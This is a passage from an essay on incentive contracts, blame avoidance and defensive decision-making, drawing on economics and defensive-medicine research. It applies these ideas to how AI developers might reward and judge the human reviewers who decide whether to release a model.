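The salary has cancelled out, because it only divides the gain between them. The total is highest when its slope, 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rbv*, is zero, and therefore when

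*b* = 1/(1 + *rcv*)

With *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, a fixed salary produces no effort and no gain in this model.

| Noise variance (*v*) | Best share (*b*) | Total gain with the best share | Total gain if the employee bears all the risk (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −3.50 |

The best share never reaches zero, but when results are very noisy it is small and achieves little. Setting the share too high is a much worse mistake than setting it to zero. When the variance is 4, an employer that makes pay depend entirely on results does far worse than one that ignores them.

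Holmström defends the straight-line pay rule because it is hard to manipulate. A salesperson with a monthly target may delay a sale once the target is met or out of reach. Under a straight-line rule, each sale adds the same amount to pay. He and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that such a rule is optimal when results build up gradually and the employee can adjust effort along the way. A safety team's serious incidents do not build up gradually, so the formula can't set a reviewer's bonus. But reviewers still bear risk, so more noise is still a reason to make their pay depend less on the result.

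In the laboratory experiment in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, by Corgnet and Hernán-González, people playing employers set pay roughly in line with the formula. When the link between effort and output was noisier, they raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay. But the workers then produced substantially more than in the less noisy condition despite their weaker incentives, which the standard model does not predict.

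### Work that nobody measures

The formula covers a job with one task. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider employees with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. A bonus then affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

Suppose an employee is responsible for both a model's launch date and the quality of its tests. Anyone can check the date, but a poor test often looks as good as a thorough one until something goes wrong. The employee is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The company asks for 20 hours on each task. If the value of the work is the hours spent on the launch multiplied by the hours spent on testing, it is 400. The company then introduces a bonus for launching early. An hour on the launch now earns more than an hour on testing, so the employee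 stops testing. Even if the bonus persuades the employee to work 50 hours, the work's value falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

Holmström and Milgrom prove the general version using the example of a builder whose speed can be measured but whose attention to detail can't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed wage is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk and speed can be measured perfectly.

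Most jobs are less extreme, because people care about doing good work and switching between tasks has a cost. Suppose the company can measure progress on the launch exactly and test quality not at all. The best bonus for an additional hour on the launch is then

value of an hour on the launch − (value of an hour of testing × hours of testing displaced)

If an hour on the launch is worth 10, an hour of testing is worth 15, and each extra hour on the launch displaces half an hour of testing, the best launch bonus is 2.5. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best bonus is −2. That would mean charging the employee for progress on the launch, but the employee could then earn money by holding it up, so in practice the company should pay no launch bonus. If the tasks help each other, for example because better testing tools also speed up launches, the bonus can be larger than it would be for the launch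 alone.

A company could instead pay for quality directly, using whatever imperfect measure it has, but a bad measure can be worse than none. One of Leaver's examples is the number of phone calls an official attempts, which the official could increase by leaving the phone on automatic dial. A safety team that earned a bonus for each test it ran could similarly raise its count by running trivial tests.

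Another solution is to split the job. Holmström and Milgrom find that one person should do the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, and another should do the rest under weak ones. A launch manager could get a bonus for meeting dates, while a reviewer on a fixed salary decides whether the tests are good enough. The manager would still have a reason to pressure the reviewer, so this works only if the reviewer can refuse. Rules can also replace incentives. A ban on launching before the tests are complete limits what the manager can gain by rushing them.

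Removing bonuses does not entirely solve the problem. Holmström notes that people also work for promotion and recognition, which tend to follow achievements that superiors can see. A reviewer on a fixed salary could still neglect testing if the company promotes people for successful launches.

Several scandals fit this pattern. The bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer, and some opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Holmström reports that these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, while the penalties alone came to $185 million. He also thinks pressure for successful exploration at BP was probably one cause of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, because the company could easily measure discoveries but could not easily check how strictly people followed safety rules. The spill had other causes, so it is weaker evidence for the theory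 than the false accounts, which counted directly towards managers' bonuses.

People can also improve a measured result by choosing easier cases. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) reports that when New York's health department published hospitals' death rates, hospitals had a reason to treat the healthiest patients, and outcomes became dramatically worse for severely ill ones. Wang and colleagues propose rewarding the total improvement over what would have happened without treatment. A safety team judged on its incident rate would have a similar reason to avoid the most dangerous models, where its work might be most useful. Under the same remedy, the team would get credit for the incidents it prevented. But someone would have to estimate how many incidents would have happened without the team, which is harder than the equivalent estimate for hospitals,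 because hospitals have records of many untreated patients.

### When the employer does not know what to do

If noise weakens the case for paying by results, such pay should be less common in uncertain settings. Prendergast (2002) reviewed the evidence in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* and found little support for this prediction. Among 11 studies of executives and options grants, three found the expected pattern, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm land in return for part of the crop, found that the farmers kept a larger share where returns were more variable. Firms also tended to use franchises, which give managers strong incentives, in riskier settings.

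Prendergast's explanation is that when there is more uncertainty, the employer also knows less about what the employee should be doing. He imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company understands Canada, so it tells its manager there what to do, checks the work and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia and might give the wrong instructions, so it lets the manager there decide and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

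In his model, an employee can pursue one of two projects that look equally promising to the employer. The projects' true values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, and the employee knows both. If the employer only checks effort, the employee picks the more enjoyable project, and the company gets an average one. If pay depends on output, the employee picks the better project, which is worth about 0.56σ more on average. Measuring output costs more than checking effort, so the employer should pay by results only when this gain exceeds the extra cost plus a small allowance for the employee's lost enjoyment. If the extra cost is 1 and the allowance is negligible, σ has to be above about 1.8. With three projects, the gain rises to 0.85σ, so the case for paying by results is stronger in complex jobs, where employees have more options.

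This is a serious argument against paying people only for following a procedure. An AI developer's managers may not know which tests would reveal a new model's faults. If they reward reviewers for completing a fixed list, they won't benefit from what the reviewers know about better tests. Rewarding reviewers for finding real faults would give them a reason to use that knowledge.

Prendergast recognises that the argument depends on having a good measure of output. If Armenian accounts are easier to falsify than Canadian ones, paying by profit could do more harm in Armenia, and the relationship could reverse. The same applies to safety work, where a confirmed fault is a fairly good measure of what a tester has found but an absence of reported incidents is a poor one.

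### Room for early failure

Paying for results can also discourage people from trying anything new. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models an employee who works for two periods and can use either a familiar method or a new one. The new method is more likely to fail at first, but a success would show that it is better than the old one.

Suppose a familiar test finds a certain kind of fault half the time. A new test either always finds it or never does, and has a 36% chance of working. Using the familiar test twice gives one success on average. Trying the new test first, then repeating it if it works or going back to the familiar one if it fails, gives an average of 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 1.04 successes. The company should want the employee to try the new test first, even though it will probably fail.

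Now suppose the employee earns a fixed amount for each success but loses the job after a failure in the first period. The employee would then average 0.75 paid successes with the familiar test and only 0.72 with the new one, so the threat of dismissal makes the worse plan more attractive.

Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging experiments tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. An employee who fails and then succeeds should earn more than one who succeeds and then fails, although their total results are the same. Even someone who fails twice may deserve more than someone who succeeds only at first, since early success can be a sign that the person kept to the familiar method. The employee also needs prompt feedback and a credible promise that the company won't change the terms after the first failure. The threat of dismissal discourages both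 idleness and experiments.

Manso and Florian Ederer tested these ideas in a laboratory experiment that compared three ways of paying participants to run a business. Participants who were rewarded for long-term success and not penalized for early failure explored more than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay, and more of them discovered a new business strategy. The threat of termination could undermine this effect, but less so when participants were guaranteed a payment if terminated. Manso also tested the ideas in scientific research with Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin. They found that funding encouraged creativity when funders tolerated early failure and waited a long time before judging the results.

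The laboratory experiment better isolates the effect of pay, while the study of scientists concerns real careers. Neither covered work in which a failure harms other people. For an AI developer, the findings support tolerating a new testing method that finds nothing, since the company can run it alongside the old one, but they don't support the same tolerance for releasing a dangerous model to see what happens.

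### Comparison with peers

If luck affects everyone in an industry, an employer can remove much of its effect on pay by comparing people with their peers. This is relative performance pay, and it follows from the informativeness principle. A manager doesn't control a rival's profits, but an employer can use them to help judge whether a good year was due to the manager or to conditions across the industry.

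In the earlier formula, suppose the noise has a variance of 4, of which 3.75 is shared with everyone in the industry and 0.25 is personal. Subtracting the average result of many peers removes the shared part and raises the best share from 0.11 to 0.67. Subtracting only one peer's result also removes the shared part but adds that peer's personal luck, so the remaining variance is 0.5 and the best share is 0.5. If there were no shared luck, subtracting peers' results would only add noise.

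Economists call it pay for luck when executives' pay rises with events they did not cause, such as an increase in the price of oil. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* cites Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2001 work as one of the studies testing whether chief executives' contracts leave out useful information. Boards that leave out easily available information about the industry may be wasting money on incentives that reward luck.

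There may be good reasons not to remove all the effects of luck from pay. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that the benefit of a more precise measure falls towards zero as the conflict between employer and employee weakens, which could justify some pay for luck. Holmström adds that an oil executive should respond to oil prices when deciding how much to invest, so completely removing their effect on pay could distort those decisions. He also warns that people who compete with their colleagues for pay may stop helping them, or may agree with them not to work too hard.

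AI developers could use peer comparisons when a newly discovered attack defeats several companies' safeguards in the same month. In most years, however, no company would have a known serious incident, so subtracting the peer average would change nothing. A careless team would also look average if every other team were equally careless. And a bonus for outperforming rivals could make everyone less safe by discouraging teams from sharing what they learn about attacks.

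### Losses larger than any penalty

The economist James Mirrlees found a case in which punishing only extremely bad results, but very severely, works almost perfectly. Suppose that noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and that high effort raises the average result from 0 to 1. A result of −3 is about 33 times as likely under low effort as under high effort, and a result of −5 about 245 times. The employer can therefore pay a fixed wage except after an extremely bad result, which almost never happens to someone who works hard, and make the punishment for such a result severe enough to deter slacking.

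Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. One problem for safety work is that the extreme result has to be overwhelming evidence of low effort, but in the example with sound and weak teams, an incident is only three times as likely after low effort. Another is that the punishment has to be unlimited, but in his 1979 paper, Holmström assumes a lower limit on pay because an employee cannot lose more than they own.

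That limit matters a great deal for a reviewer deciding whether to release a model. In the earlier case, releasing now carries a 6% risk of an incident, and delaying reduces it to 1%. Suppose the company can make the reviewer lose at most the equivalent of two years' pay after an incident. The extra 5 percentage points of risk then cost the reviewer about five weeks' pay on average. If the bonus for launching on time were larger than that, a reviewer who cared only about money would release now, however much harm an incident could do.

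Companies have the same problem on a larger scale, because a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes has too little financial reason to prevent it. If the company in the release example has assets worth only 40 units, the delay saves it an average of 0.05 × 40, or 2 units, but costs it 3. For everyone together, the delay is worthwhile because it prevents an average of 5 units of harm. If the incident would cost 10,000 units, the delay would prevent an average of 500 units of harm, but the company would still save only 2. A heavier fine would make no difference, because the company could not pay it.

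Better contracts within the company do not solve this. In the standard models, the employer bears whatever loss the employee causes, so an employee who serves the employer well also avoids waste. When outsiders bear most of the loss, a well-designed bonus makes the employee better at pursuing a goal that leaves those outsiders out. The employer and employee in these models also know how likely each result is under each choice, which nobody knows for a new kind of AI model.

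An employer or regulator that cannot rely on penalties after a disaster has to act before one. It can check the work itself, require certain tests, or reduce the reward for launching quickly. In the reviewer's case, cutting the launch bonus to less than five weeks' pay would reverse the decision without raising the penalty.

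## How punishing bad results produces defensive decisions

Companies penalise bad results to make people careful. But an employee can avoid the penalty either by preventing the bad result or by having a good excuse when it happens. When an excuse is easier to arrange than prevention, people tend to make defensive decisions, choosing whatever is easiest to justify.

### How staff learn what is safe

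Blame usually starts when something goes wrong and somebody asks who was responsible, and poor figures can be enough to prompt it. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance.

The person under suspicion then has to justify the choice. Outcome bias and hindsight bias make a personal judgement hard to defend, because the danger looks obvious once the harm has happened. Someone who followed the standard procedure can say that anyone else would have done the same. So two employees can take equal risks and have equally bad luck, and only the one who relied on personal judgement loses a promotion.

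De Reyck and Degraeve describe a boss who fires a manager for a result that the manager could not control. The rest of the organisation sees that making a good decision does not protect them, and people stop taking initiatives. This account comes from the two professors' experience of businesses, and they offer no data for it. It also doesn't fully explain why people become defensive, because if nothing protected them from blame, they would have no reason to prefer one choice over another. They become defensive because they learn that some choices are easier to excuse, and doing nothing is often one of them.

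### The blame calculation

Suppose an employee can follow the standard procedure or use personal judgement. The procedure fails 5% of the time, and managers blame the employee for 10% of those failures. Personal judgement fails only 3% of the time, but managers blame the employee for 90% of those failures. Blame costs the employee 100 units in lost pay and prospects. These numbers are invented. The expected penalty is

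chance of failure × chance of blame after a failure × penalty

| | Chance of failure | Chance of blame after a failure | Expected penalty | Failures in 1,000 decisions | Failures that lead to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| Personal judgement | 3% | 90% | 2.7 | 30 | 27 |

An employee who wants to avoid blame will follow the procedure, although it fails more often than judgement. Judgement becomes the safer choice for the employee only if its failure rate is below 0.5/(0.9 × 100), or about 0.56%, which is one-ninth of the procedure's failure rate.

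The company may not notice the problem. If the staff follow the procedure in all 1,000 decisions, the company has 20 more failures but blames somebody 22 fewer times. A board that looked only at disciplinary cases would think things had improved.

Heavier penalties lead to more defensive decisions. The size of the penalty doesn't change which option carries less blame, but it can change what employees choose if they also care about the organisation. Using judgement prevents two failures in every 100 decisions and raises the employee's expected penalty by 2.2 units per decision. An employee will therefore use it only if preventing one failure is worth more than 110 units to them personally. If the company doubles the penalty, that threshold rises to 220, and some conscientious employees will stop using their judgement.

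The distortion in the example comes from excusing one kind of failure much more readily than another. If managers blamed the employee for 90% of failures under either option, the expected penalties would be 4.5 for the procedure and 2.7 for judgement, and the employee would choose judgement, the better option. That policy would still punish many people for bad luck, and the company would have to pay them more to accept the risk. If managers keep blaming the employee for 10% of failed procedures, judgement becomes the safer choice only when they blame the employee for fewer than about 17% of failed judgements.

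### Ways to avoid blame

Sticking to the rules is the simplest defence, but an employee who wants to use judgement can also spread the blame by asking others to sign off on the decision. If everyone who signs shares any blame equally, one colleague's signature cuts the employee's expected penalty from 2.7 to 1.35. Six people, including the employee, must sign to bring it to 0.45, just below the penalty for following the procedure. The five extra signatures may not improve the decision, and each one takes time.

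*C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) describes managers who hire a consulting firm after they have already decided what to do, so that they can blame the firm if the plan fails. The title is short for "cover your ass", a common name for this kind of behaviour.

People can also protect themselves by delaying a decision, because nobody can point to its bad results until it is made. A common way to delay while looking careful is to ask for one more report. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, applies the term in its title to public officials who could do something useful for the public but, for fear of a personal loss, do something else or nothing.

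Another defence is to do what everyone else does. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This can be rational for the managers, though it is inefficient for society. In the model, able managers tend to see the same evidence, while less able managers see only noise. Even good evidence can mislead, because part of an investment's value is unpredictable. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes the effect as sharing the blame, since a manager whose investment does badly looks better if others made the same choice.

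An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able, and two managers consider an investment that will fail. Able managers all see the same evidence, which has a 30% chance of wrongly favouring the investment. Each of the others has a 50% chance of wrongly favouring it, independently of everyone else. An observer who assumes that both managers used their own judgement can then work out the chance that the second one is able:

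| Second manager's choice | First manager also invested | First manager declined |
|---|---|---|
| Invested (wrong) | 53% | 20% |
| Declined (right) | 47% | 64% |

A manager who is wrong alone looks much worse than one who is wrong along with another manager, because two able managers would have agreed. In this example, being wrong with the first manager is even slightly better for the second manager's reputation than being right alone. The real effect should be weaker, because an observer who suspected copying would give less credit for agreement.

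In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding does not depend on able managers seeing the same evidence, except in degenerate cases. One explanation is that a colleague's choice is a clue to which option will succeed, so someone who wants to look like a good forecaster has a reason to follow it, even against their own information.

Copying can make people reckless as well as cautious. Artinger and colleagues mention investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying. Similarly, an AI developer that runs the same tests as its rivals can say after an incident that it met the industry's standard. If all developers reason this way, they will all miss the same faults.

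Fear of blame can also discourage people from writing down precise risk estimates. Suppose a reviewer writes that a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident. If one happens, investigators can quote the figure and ask why the reviewer thought 2% was acceptable. If the reviewer raises the estimate to 5% after new tests, the change may look like an admission that the first figure was wrong. It is safer for the reviewer to write that the risks "appear manageable", because investigators will find such a vague statement hard to fault, but the vagueness also makes the assessment less useful to colleagues.

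Finally, people can try to make someone else responsible. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave hard decisions to others, or switch to the popular position. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish blame avoidance in anticipation of trouble from blame avoidance in reaction to it. They use Christopher Hood's (2011) terms "blame makers" and "blame takers" for those who blame and those who are blamed. Defensive decisions are the anticipatory kind, since a possible blame taker makes them to prepare for an accusation that may never come.

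*Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. An employee who accepts blame may get less credit for leadership, because the person judging them is a boss who may need someone to hold responsible.

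### Evidence from public offices

Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration to estimate how common defensive decisions are. They explained the term and asked the managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. The behaviour was widespread at all six levels of the hierarchy.

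The managers also rated how their teams responded to failure, including whether the first response to an error was to look for the person responsible. Those who described their teams as more constructive about failure reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was −0.31, so the team's response to failure accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation between managers. Managers who felt more able to speak up to their superiors also reported fewer defensive decisions, but that correlation was only −0.15.

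These figures may not represent all of the roughly 20,000 managers, because the invitation was passed down the hierarchy and the researchers estimate that it reached only 1,500 to 2,700 of them. They think the results are conservative, because people tend to underreport such behaviour and bosses who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the invitation. The correlation also doesn't show that blame caused the defensive decisions, since a manager who is unhappy at work might give gloomy answers to both questions.

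The managers' examples suggest that fear of punishment is only part of the explanation. About 35% of the examples concerned avoiding conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% concerned giving in to pressure from above. One manager kept a senior colleague who was damaging the team to avoid a confrontation over moving him, and parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Another gave in to pressure from superiors and appointed an internal candidate over a better-qualified external one. Changing how the organisation responds to bad results might not have prevented either decision.

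A later experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation scenarios that varied in whether the leader behaved authentically and whether the team had psychological safety, the shared belief that people can admit mistakes and raise problems without punishment or embarrassment. Managers made more defensive decisions when both were missing. An authentic leader made up for a lack of psychological safety, but brought no further improvement when the team already had it. The researchers' first estimate of the cost of missed opportunities was 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue. Because the managers responded to imagined situations, the experiment shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size in real workplaces.

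### Evidence from hospitals

Doctors who fear lawsuits may practise defensive medicine, ordering tests they consider unnecessary or avoiding patients who seem likely to sue. In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed physicians in Pennsylvania during a crisis in malpractice insurance. According to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*, 824 physicians in six specialties replied, or 65% of those surveyed, and 93% of them said they practised defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used clinically unnecessary imaging. Of all respondents, 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complex problems.

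According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005), specialists often used technology to calm demanding patients, boost their own confidence or create a record of evidence that confirmed their judgement. The Trusts, which funded the research, add that the percentages were far higher than in earlier studies, perhaps because lawsuits and insurance premiums were a major worry in Pennsylvania at the time.

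Defensive medicine may well protect the doctor. The review *Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which providers who spent about $39,000 per hospitalisation had a 0.3% risk of a malpractice claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those who spent about $20,000. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the extra spending did not necessarily prevent claims. If it did, patients and insurers paid most of the cost of protecting the doctors.

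A defensive habit can also become the new standard. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of American neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered imaging solely for defensive purposes. The article gives the example of back pain, where a scan is becoming a routine part of the first examination, although doctors in the past might have used the patient's history and a physical examination to decide whether to order one. Once most doctors order the scan, a doctor who doesn't would have to defend that choice as a personal judgement.

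Rules about the burden of proof can have a similar effect. In 2002, China's Supreme People's Court reversed the burden of proof in medical injury cases, which made it easier for patients to sue. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* reports that some hospitals responded with defensive medicine and overtreatment. That would make sense if doctors expected to have to prove that they had done everything possible, but the paper describes what followed the change and doesn't measure its effect.

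Surveys like these show that doctors feel the pressure, but not how much it changes what they do. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber measured this using an unusual rule in the US Military Health System. Active-duty troops could not sue over negligent care from military doctors on a base, but they could sue over negligent care at a civilian facility. Their dependants could sue in either place. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains how the researchers used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 to separate the effect of the rule from other differences between the hospitals.

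Suppose that care on base cost 9% less than care elsewhere for troops and 4% less for dependants. The 4% would reflect general differences between the two kinds of hospital, and the remaining 5 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of immunity from lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and many troops moved to places where they could sue.

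Both methods gave about the same answer. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, and their doctors ordered 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence in death rates or readmissions that these patients did worse. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) describes the evidence for the 5% figure as suggestive. The figure could differ elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary and troops are healthier than most patients. Since the study, Congress has created an administrative process for troops' malpractice claims, though troops still cannot take them to a civilian court, according to American Homefront Project's *A New Law Allows Troops To Seek Compensation For Malpractice*.

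A survey in which 93% of doctors report defensive medicine is compatible with a 5% change in care, because a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year could truthfully answer yes. The interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* gives the military study's conclusion that the behaviour is real but has a limited effect on American health spending. Lawsuits are also only one source of blame. A military doctor might still worry about colleagues, superiors or a damaged career, so removing every penalty might have had a larger effect.

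*Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice*, from the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, found that most defensive medicine has some benefit. But fear of liability makes doctors so unwilling to tolerate uncertainty that they order expensive extra tests with very small expected benefits. The same could be true of an AI developer's tests, so a test isn't necessarily worth the delay just because it might find something.

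### Penalties for incidents and penalties for delay

Doctors over-test partly because patients are more likely to sue over a missed disease than over an unnecessary scan. If hospitals instead punished every unnecessary scan and nobody sued over missed diseases, doctors would probably test too little. People become too cautious or too reckless depending on which bad result is punished.

The release example from the first section shows both possibilities. An incident causes a loss of 100 units, a delay causes a loss of 3, and delay reduces the chance of an incident to 1%. Suppose the company penalizes the reviewer by the full amount of each loss, and the reviewer wants only to minimize the expected penalty.

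| Chance of an incident on release now | Right choice | Only incidents carry a penalty | Only delays carry a penalty | Both carry a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | Delay (1, against 2 for release) | Release (0, against 3 for delay) | Release (2, against 4 for delay) |
| 6% | Delay | Delay (1, against 6 for release) | Release (0, against 3 for delay) | Delay (4, against 6 for release) |

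When only delays carry a penalty, the reviewer in both rows faces no penalty for release and a penalty of 3 for delay, however dangerous the model is. When only incidents carry a penalty, the reviewer delays any model that the extra tests would make even slightly safer. When both penalties are in proportion to the losses, the reviewer makes the right choice each time. Penalties a tenth the size of the losses would lead to the same choices, because only the ratio between the two penalties matters.

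Even well-proportioned penalties can lead to bad decisions when reviewers have a good excuse. Suppose a company's official penalty for an incident is 33 times its penalty for a delay, but managers accept "we ran the standard tests" as a defence after nine incidents out of ten, while penalising every delay. The expected penalty is then *p* × 0.1 × 100 for releasing a model, where *p* is the chance of an incident, and 3.1 for delaying it. The reviewer will release any model with a risk below 31%, although the right cut-off is 4%.

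A delay that protects the reviewer from blame can still be the right decision. As noted in the first section, delaying even the 2% model is right if an incident would do more than 300 units of harm, whatever the reviewer's motives. A delay is defensive only if the reviewer believed release was the better choice, which is hard to show from outside.

### The case for rules

Companies still have good reasons to keep their procedures. A good procedure preserves lessons from experience, including failures that happened before the current staff arrived. It also limits bias. Battini and Decarolis point out that much of administrative law exists to stop officials from putting a particular interest ahead of the public's. A reviewer whose friends are eager to launch a model has a similar conflict, and a fixed list of required tests limits how much it can affect the review. Rules also make conduct predictable,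 so other teams can plan around them and outsiders can check whether the company followed them.

Rules can even reduce defensive behaviour. Studdert and colleagues recommended clinical guidelines aimed at common defensive practices. If a certain kind of patient doesn't need a scan under the guidelines, a doctor who doesn't order one is following standard procedure and can defend the decision. The desire to avoid blame then favours skipping the unnecessary scan.

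Following a procedure rigidly does harm only where personal judgement would do better. Suppose that 90 of every 100 cases are ordinary, and that the procedure fails in 3% of these and judgement in 5%. In the 10 unusual cases, the procedure fails 23% of the time and judgement still fails 5%.

| Policy | Failures in 90 ordinary cases | Failures in 10 unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the procedure | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
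| Always use judgement | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Use judgement only in unusual cases | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The best policy is to follow the procedure but allow exceptions, provided that staff can recognise an unusual case. But people often think their own case is special. If staff also made exceptions in half of the ordinary cases, the total would rise from 3.2 to 4.1. If they did so in all of them, it would return to 5.0 and the benefit would disappear.

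Allowing employees to make exceptions is not enough if managers keep assigning blame in the same way. With the blame rates from the earlier calculation, an employee with an unusual case faces an expected penalty of 2.3 for following the procedure and 4.5 for using judgement. The employee will follow the procedure, even though it is more than four times as likely to fail. The employee would use judgement only if managers assigned blame for fewer than 46% of failed exceptions. To do that, managers would have to be able to tell sensible exceptions from careless ones after both had ended badly.

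## Judging a decision by what was known when it was made

When a sensible exception and a careless one both end badly, one way to tell them apart is by the reasons for each. The decision-maker writes down the reasons before anyone knows the result, and someone else grades them and records the grades before learning the result.

### Writing the record

A decision record is a dated note of the options, evidence, probabilities and reasons behind a choice, written before the result is known. Ariely recommends that companies document a manager's crucial assumptions in this way. If the assumptions were valid and circumstances then changed, he would neither punish nor reward the manager. He would reward managers for making sound assumptions explicit, looking ahead, using the available information, considering all the options and avoiding conflicts of interest.

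The date matters because hindsight bias would distort any estimate made later. The bias also makes people learn less from events. The online essay *Hindsight bias* explains that people who underestimate how surprising the past was test their theories weakly, and so find little reason to change them. A dated estimate of 2% records how unlikely the event seemed beforehand.

The record should state probabilities and losses separately, because a choice alone shows neither. A reviewer who delays a model may think an incident is likely, or unlikely but terrible. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, developed a way to measure how closely someone's choices follow expected utility theory without looking at any results. In his simulations, a realistic number of choices was enough to estimate this closeness well, but not to separate what the decision-maker believed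 from what they wanted.

In the release example, a reviewer who favours release might write this:

| Part of the record | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Release now, or delay for more tests |
| Evidence | No serious failure in 500 runs of the standard tests, all in English |
| Probabilities | Chance of a serious incident: 2% on release now, 1% after delay |
| Losses | Incident: 100 units, counting harm to outsiders. Delay: 3 units |
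| Recommendation | Release now (expected loss of 2, against 4 for delay) |
| What would change it | A risk estimate above 4% |
| Forecast to check soon | 20% chance that users get round a safeguard within a month |

### Grading without the result

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much knowing the result distorts this kind of judgement. Participants heard evidence about a precaution that would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage to a bakery, so it was worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the people who decided in advance, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Of those who heard the same evidence but knew that the flood had happened, 57% thought that leaving out the precaution had been negligent (both figures are from Rachlinski, 2000, *Heuristics and Biases in the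 Courts*).

Rachlinski found no known technique that makes judgements in hindsight match those made in advance. Researchers have warned people about hindsight bias, paid them for accuracy and asked them for detailed analysis, without much success. The bias shrinks somewhat when people explain in detail how things could have turned out differently. He considers this too foreign to courtroom procedure, though a company could use it. Keeping the result from the grader is more effective.

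The surest way to judge a decision by what was known when it was made is to grade it before there is a result. This also fits Ariely's advice to reward good decisions at the time people make them. If a company waits and sends a grader records only after incidents, the grader knows how each one ended. The company could mix one such record with nine from releases without incidents, but that won't work if the incident was in the news, because the grader will recognize it.

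The grader answers four questions. For the record above, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Grade (0 to 3) | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewer consider the sensible options? | 2 | Left out a release to a few customers first |
| Did the reviewer look for the right evidence? | 1 | Skipped a cheap test in other languages |
| Do the probabilities fit the evidence? | 2 | 2% fits the English results, but 2.8% is a better overall estimate |
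| Does the choice follow from the probabilities and losses? | 3 | Yes, and the losses include harm to outsiders |

The grader's 2.8% is an average over two possibilities. The grader sees an 80% chance that the model is as safe in other languages as in English, which would make 2% correct, and a 20% chance that it is less safe in them, which would make the overall risk 6%. On this estimate, release loses 2.8 units on average and delay loses 4, so the reviewer picked the better option.

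The low grade for evidence is still fair. Suppose the language test would have shown which risk was true. The reviewer could then have released the model if the risk was 2% and delayed it if the risk was 6%, for an average loss of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4, or 2.4 units. If running the test added 0.1 units of loss, skipping it raised the average loss by 0.3. A single total would hide this, because a good grade for arithmetic would offset the low grade for evidence.

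The four questions don't cover whether the reviewer followed the procedure. A reviewer could show poor judgement on a complete form, for example by reporting that a safeguard failed in one test out of ten and then putting the odds at 2% without explaining why. Another reviewer, with an hour to decide, might leave half the form blank and get the odds and the choice right. A company may reasonably want complete forms too, but it should record completeness and quality of judgement separately.

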